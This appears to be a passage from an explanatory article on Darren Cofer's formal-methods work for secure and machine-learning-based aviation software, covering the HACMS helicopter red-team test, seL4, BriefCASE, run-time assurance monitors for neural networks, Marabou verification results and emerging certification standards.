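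Suppose the claim is that an unmanned aircraft executes only unmodified commands from its ground station. Engineers must provide evidence that the encryption is sound and show that every command passes through the decryption component before reaching the software that acts on it. Resolute checks the path of the commands by tracing the connections in the model. If an engineer later adds a connection that bypasses decryption, the claim fails the next time the tool runs, whereas an argument in a separate document could stay unchanged and become false. Resolute cannot check whether the encryption evidence is adequate or whether the argument's rules make sense.

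### HACMS: attacking a helicopter

DARPA's HACMS programme let the team test these tools against professional attackers. The programme began in August 2012 and was planned as three 18-month phases, each ending in an attempt to break into the vehicles, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Rockwell Collins was the lead contractor for aircraft, and Cofer was the team's principal investigator.

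The team worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes how they combined several kinds of evidence. They used AGREE to check, among other things, that the helicopter obeyed a ground station only within that station's authority, so that a station with permission to control the camera could not change the route. Lee Pike and others at the company Galois developed Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. The team rewrote all the quadcopter's flight control functions and the helicopter's critical control and communication functions in Ivory.

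On both aircraft, the computer that communicated with the outside world ran seL4, a microkernel, or very small operating-system core, that controls which programs can communicate. Gerwin Klein, June Andronick, Gernot Heiser and others in Australia had developed it. In Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016), Cofer singled out its complete proof of correctness, from high-level security specifications down to the binary code on the aircraft. The proof means that programs can reach each other only through permitted connections. A faulty program can still misuse the connections it has, so the applications needed their own evidence.

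The attackers, the Red Team, had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. They had earlier compromised the aircraft's original software so thoroughly that they could have crashed or diverted it. They started their attack on the protected helicopter from the inside. Fisher explained in *Formal Methods at Scale* that they installed their code in a partition that ran the camera software on Linux, next to the partition with the security-critical code. They did not gain control of the helicopter, and by the end of the programme the team was confident enough to allow an attack in flight with a person on board.

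This is stronger evidence than a proof alone, because attackers look for mistakes in the assumptions as well as in the software. But a failed attack rules out only the methods the attackers thought of and had time to try. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Cofer said the team had proofs that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. That claim is too strong, because the 2018 paper describes software that is provably secure against "many classes" of attack and lists important exceptions. An attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity can issue any command, even one that crashes the aircraft, and commands may not arrive if an attacker jams the radio.

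The chain of proof also had gaps. The helicopter's flight control computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the computer running seL4 separated the flight control computer from the outside world. Another tool, Trusted Build, generated the final software from the AADL model. The team had verified the code that programs on seL4 used to communicate with each other, but not most of Trusted Build itself.

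### CASE: from a research team to ordinary engineers

HACMS depended on some of the world's leading specialists. Cofer's next DARPA project, under the Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) programme, aimed to make the approach repeatable, as he explained in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer). He was principal investigator for the Collins team, which built BriefCASE, a set of tools for finding security weaknesses in an AADL model and changing the design to remove them. His Collins co-authors on the main 2022 article about BriefCASE were Isaac Amundson, Junaid Babar, David Hardin and Slind.

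The article illustrates the process with a surveillance drone. The original design had four software components on its mission computer, including an old route planner that ran on Linux. Analysis tools identified the planner and the ground station as the main routes for an attack, and the engineers added seven security requirements. BriefCASE modified the model to meet them. It moved the planner into a virtual machine on seL4, so the old code could run unchanged but not interfere with anything else. It also inserted filters to block malformed messages and monitors to raise an alert if, for instance, a planned route entered a forbidden zone.

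AGREE checked that the contracts of the new design fitted together. A tool called SPLAT, which relies on the HOL4 theorem prover, then generated code for the filters and monitors from their contracts and proved that the compiled code had the same meaning as the contracts. The generated code sometimes pauses to reclaim memory. Cofer and his co-authors had not found this to be a problem, but warned that it could matter where timing must be strictly predictable.

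A filter cannot help if an attacker takes over the ground station and sends well-formed commands. The drone therefore uses remote attestation to check that the station's software is intact. It sends a request with a fresh number, so that the station cannot reuse an old answer. A program on the station measures the control software and returns a signed report, and the drone accepts commands only if the report is satisfactory. But this program runs on Linux, which an attacker may also have altered. A second program, which seL4 keeps separate from Linux, therefore measures both Linux and the first program.

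The team demonstrated the drone software against a variety of attacks. It also applied BriefCASE to the mission computers of a military helicopter, where pilots and soldiers wanted to connect wireless devices to the existing avionics. According to Cofer, the team built a gateway on seL4 that monitored messages to and from the devices, and used attestation to check the software of any device that tried to connect.

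In the position paper *Formal Methods at Scale*, Cofer and Wilding observed that engineers develop large systems with whiteboards, spreadsheets and diagrams, then record their choices in documents that soon go out of date. They wanted to replace these informal models with formal ones that keep the concepts engineers already use. Engineers could then generate code, safety analyses, tests and certification evidence from the same model. Their argument assumes that companies will keep one detailed model up to date throughout a project, which would itself be a considerable change.

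Development teams may adopt formal methods for reasons other than technical merit. *Injecting Formal Methods Into the Mainstream* (Collins Aerospace slides, 2019) lists five arguments that the company's specialists used with these teams: formal methods are better, they are cheaper, competitors use them, competitors can't use them, and the customer insists on them.

### PROVERS and the INSPECTA project

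DARPA's PROVERS programme addresses the problem of getting formal methods adopted. Cofer leads the Collins project in the programme, INSPECTA, according to his biography for the 2025 seL4 Summit. In *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, he noted that large internet companies already use formal methods in production, while defence companies still face barriers. The project aims to make the tools usable by the existing defence workforce and to build them into a company's automated process for developing software and gathering certification evidence. These aims fit the company's 2013 survey, in which education and tools were the two most common barriers.

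Like HACMS, INSPECTA uses seL4, but it replaces Ivory with Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. More engineers know Rust than Ivory, which should make the approach easier to adopt. The team plans to demonstrate it on the mission computer for Air Launched Effects, drones that other aircraft release in flight. They intend to model the system's architecture, keep the older code in virtual machines, rewrite selected critical parts in Rust and verify the most important safety and security properties.

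## The move to machine learning: monitors, tests and flight trials

While the CASE project was under way, Cofer led the Collins Aerospace team in Assured Autonomy, a DARPA programme on aircraft and vehicles that rely on learning-enabled components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from machine learning. The team's contract number dates the contract to the 2018 fiscal year, and Cofer was presenting results by 2020.

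According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a website for the programme's software, Collins worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, which does computer science research. Boeing supplied the aircraft applications. A basic obstacle for the partners was that, for civil certification, developers are expected to specify and verify a component's behaviour completely before anyone uses it.

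### Why coverage reveals little about a neural network

In ordinary software, each line should trace to a requirement, so if no requirements-based test runs a line, that line may be unintended functionality. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Cofer argued that checking for such lines fails for neural networks. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations, called neurons. Training sets the numbers used in those calculations, called weights, and nothing in the resulting code traces to a requirement.

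A tiny network might compute a steering command by multiplying an aircraft's distance from the centreline by one weight and its heading by another, then adding the results. A single test would run every line of its code. That test would still give full coverage if training had produced a wrong weight, which could steer the aircraft off the runway. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) cited a case in which one randomly chosen input exercised all of a network's code.

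In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer explained that a neural network can behave in unintended ways because of the examples used to train it, or because a new input produces a pattern of activity that never occurred in training. Code coverage reveals neither problem. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), he also asked how engineers could tell whether a dataset was complete and representative.

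His argument applies to the coverage measures in DO-178C. It does not rule out better ones.

### Taxiing with a badly trained network

In 2020 Cofer thought engineers could not yet rely on formal methods for networks either. His team therefore used run-time assurance, a design in which monitors check an untrusted component as it runs and switch to a safe alternative when needed. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but the rest of the system should keep that from affecting safety.

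The design followed F3269-17, an ASTM International standard for unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The hope behind the standard is that developers can keep improving the complex function without recertifying the aircraft each time, if the Federal Aviation Administration accepts the monitors.

The team tried the design on Boeing's taxiing software, in which a network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images to guide the steering. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline by conventional methods:

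| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up velocity readings | first choice |
| Computer vision | detects the line's edges and pattern | GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | adds up acceleration readings | neither of the others is available |

Adding up readings also adds up their errors, so the system uses the vision estimate to correct the GPS position and starts the inertial monitor from the best estimate available. A monitor selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issues one of three commands, NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked.

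For example, suppose an aircraft is 2 metres from the runway's edge and drifts 1 metre sideways for every 10 metres forward. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 2.5 metres, which takes it off the runway. From 5 metres per second, it needs only 6.25 metres and drifts about 0.6 metres. Slowing early therefore leaves more room for a later stop. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate, which may make the stop unnecessary.

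A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps the aircraft resume normal taxiing after a temporary SLOW or HALT. The team checked the design's contracts with AGREE and built its assurance case with Resolute. It generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at 16:00. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. In another trial, at noon, the team used a network trained only on afternoon images, and the system slowed or halted the aircraft because of its predicted position. These trials show that the monitors could contain a deliberately introduced defect, but they did not measure how often the monitors would miss an unintended one.

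### Collision avoidance in the air

A taxiing aircraft has an unusually easy safe alternative, since it can stop. In the programme's second phase, the team applied run-time assurance to a Boeing network that plans routes around other aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes such a network, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results.

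The simulator was two-dimensional and modeled the aircraft's performance conservatively. For instance, it limited turns to 3 degrees per second, although the real aircraft, a Cessna 208 Caravan, could turn at 5. Training ran for 100 million steps, or about three years of simulated time. The trained network took less than 60 milliseconds to produce a route of 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart.

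In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 percent of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft had started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and his co-authors still considered the failure rate relatively high and wrote that the network needed a safety layer. Their assumptions were also generous, since the network had perfect information and the other aircraft never changed course or reacted.

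Collins built the safety layer. When the intruder triggers an alert, the network and a separate backup planner each produce a route. The safety layer predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether each route would keep them well clear, and selects one.

Boeing flew its network on a Caravan at Grant County International Airport in Washington state in 2021. By 2022 Cofer was presenting results from a flight demonstration with run-time assurance in which a second aircraft played the intruder. The demonstration was probably part of the same trials. He said the team had used run-time assurance to "guarantee" the absence of unintended behaviour, but no flight test can establish that. Any guarantee has to come from proofs about the monitors and the backup planner, and from assumptions about what other aircraft will do.

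### What a model checker found

Cofer, Cong Liu and Boeing's Denis Osipychev also checked a collision avoidance network with Marabou, a model checker for neural networks, and published the results in 2023. Marabou searches a region of inputs for an input that violates a property. If it finds none, it has proved the property for that region. Engineers must express the region and the property as linear constraints, so they cannot use sines and cosines directly.

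The network had eight inputs, such as the distance and direction of the intruder, and two inner layers of 64 neurons each. Its one output was a turn of up to 3 degrees per second. Osipychev and colleagues reported 256 neurons per layer for the network they flew, so the findings may not apply exactly to it.

The main requirement was that the aircraft stay at least 2,000 metres apart. To prove this for whole flights, the team would have had to follow the network and the aircraft through every possible sequence of moves, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. The team instead asked only whether the network could choose a turn that would bring the aircraft closer together when they were exactly 2,000 metres apart.

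The distance between the aircraft changes at the rate *v*ᵢ cos *α* − *v*ₒ cos *φ*, where *v*ᵢ is the intruder's speed and *v*ₒ is the speed of the aircraft the network controls. Both angles are measured from the line that runs from the controlled aircraft to the intruder: *α* is the angle to the intruder's path, and *φ* is the angle to the controlled aircraft's new path. If the speeds are equal, the aircraft get closer whenever *α* is larger than *φ*. Marabou can handle this comparison because it is linear.

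If the intruder is on the right and heading 1 degree further to the right, the aircraft slowly draw apart. They continue to separate if the network turns its aircraft right by half a degree, but converge and break the limit if it turns right by 2 degrees. The team considered only heading differences of less than 3 degrees, because with larger ones no turn the network could make in one second would change the outcome.

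Marabou found unsafe turns for every intruder direction the team sampled, probably because the training simulations seldom reached these borderline conditions.

The team also specified sensible behaviour for six kinds of encounter, including a head-on approach and an intruder overtaking from behind. In five of the six, the network could depart from the specified behaviour. But it always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. In a separate check of five sample inputs, changing the scaled values of one input by just 0.02 could switch the network's output from a strong left turn to a right turn. Sensor noise might therefore make the aircraft weave.

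These results are warnings about the network, but they do not measure its accident rate, because Marabou did not show that an aircraft would ever reach the unsafe conditions in flight. The team also had to fix the direction to the destination in each analysis to keep the constraints linear. Engineers can still use the counterexamples to help repair the network, either by adding them to the training data or by starting new training simulations from them.

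### Test images

Neural networks that process camera images are much larger, and their requirements are harder to state. Cofer worked with researchers at the University of Minnesota on generating tests for image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories. The portal lists *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* among his papers.

Most arrangements of pixels look like noise. Realistic images vary in far fewer ways; pictures of a handwritten digit, for example, differ mainly in features such as slant and thickness. Realistic images therefore occupy a much smaller space, called a manifold, and a generator that works within it can produce new but realistic tests. But a generator that learns the manifold from existing images may miss conditions absent from those images, such as the afternoon light in the taxiing trial.

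### Can monitors be simpler than the network?

Run-time assurance relies on verifying the monitors and the backup rather than the network. Cofer noted in his 2020 slides that engineers may not be able to define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

For taxiing, the monitor and backup can largely be simple, because the monitor compares a GPS position with the runway's edge and the backup stops the aircraft. But if GPS fails, the preferred monitor has to interpret camera images, which is the problem that led Boeing to use a neural network. In the air, the monitor must predict another aircraft's path and the backup must plan a safe route, so the case for run-time assurance is weaker unless there is strong evidence that the backup planner works correctly.

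Even a simple monitor can contain mistakes. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses those that can arise when Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles, translates an engineer's specification into C code. The paper's tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that the specification and the code give the same outputs for the same inputs, and that the code either cannot crash or crashes only where the specification would.

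They found several bugs in Copilot during the project. In one, a function that returns the sign of a number gave 0 for an input of zero in the specification but 1 in the generated code. They finished in just under a year, which suggests that such proofs are practical. But CopilotVerifier cannot check whether the specification is what the engineer intended. If an engineer means to raise an alarm 3 metres from the centreline but types 30, the tool will prove that the code raises the alarm at 30.

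### Starting with minor or simple functions

Dmitriev and colleagues proposed a way to certify some networks without run-time monitors or new guidance. The method applies to level D functions, whose failure would have only minor effects. Developers would train the network before the software process begins, then treat the trained network as the detailed requirements for the code. Nobody can properly trace or review such requirements, but DO-178C sets no objectives for detailed requirements at level D, and ordinary methods can satisfy the remaining objectives.

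The argument is convincing for level D because the guidance requires less at that level, but it does not extend to more critical functions. Cofer made a similar suggestion in 2023, noting that level D testing already treats software as a black box. He thought regulators might also want information about the network's operating conditions, data and basic architecture.

He suggested starting with small networks for functions up to level A, using a few numerical inputs within known limits. Three inputs with 100 possible values each give a million combinations, few enough to test them all. If each pixel in a 100 by 100 image is either black or white, the number of possible images has more than 3,000 digits. However, conventional software can already do many of the simple jobs, so the only benefit of a small network may be saving memory or computing time.

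*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) builds on the level D argument. Its method combines manual reviews and automatic checks into a score out of 100. The researchers tried it on a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles for surveillance aircraft, and found that noise and changing surroundings reduced the network's performance. The combined score could hide a serious weakness. If its four parts counted equally, scores of 95, 95, 95 and 55 would average 85, or "strong assurance", although 55 alone would count as insufficient.

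Developers also need to know how accurate a network has to be. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) pointed out that available guidance does not explain how to turn an aircraft's safety target into performance requirements for a network. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots taxiing toward a No Entry sign. The network has 12 images in which to detect the sign, and the safety target allows a failure probability of 2 in 10,000.

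If one detection is enough to trigger the warning and misses in different images are independent, a network that missed 49 percent of individual images would meet the target, since 0.49¹² is about 0.00019. But successive images of the same sign look much alike, so a network that misses one will probably miss the next, and the real requirement would have to be much stricter.

### G-34 and the rules in late 2026

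Cofer is helping to write guidance for machine learning, as he did for DO-178C. He belongs to committee G-34 of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The committee appears in his biography for *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* but not in his 2020 biography, and the seL4 Summit listed him as a current member in 2026.

G-34 works with a group called WG-114 at EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards. Their main document has two numbers, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In the version that Cofer outlined in 2023, developers first define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They then check the trained network for three properties:

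- generalisation: it responds properly to inputs that fall between the training examples
- stability: small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output
- robustness: it responds properly near the limits of its operating conditions

Finally, they show that the software on the aircraft preserves the trained network's properties. By these definitions, the sudden switch from a left turn to a right turn that Marabou found was a failure of stability.

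*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to a Federal Aviation Administration meeting, limits the first issue of the standard to networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and to functions no more critical than level C. That excludes reinforcement learning, the method behind Boeing's collision avoidance network. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives June 2027 as the target for a separate report on that method.

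The schedule has slipped. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committees then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the document as a standard under development. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

In a 2026 keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Cofer's colleague Dmitrii Kirov said he expects formal methods to play a large role in meeting the new objectives. Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already studied this in a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023). They applied formal methods to a network that estimates how much longer equipment will last, and concluded that the tools needed to scale better to large networks. Another Collins researcher, Arthur Clavière, presented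 a formal way to evaluate generalisation in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*. The method gives a mathematical guarantee, whereas the usual statistical limits on a network's error hold only with a stated level of confidence.

EASA published its first proposed rules for artificial intelligence in November 2025, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply these rules to particular areas of aviation.

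In June 2026 EASA also extended its concept paper on artificial intelligence to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. So EASA is already considering networks like Boeing's, which the first issue of ARP6983 will not cover.
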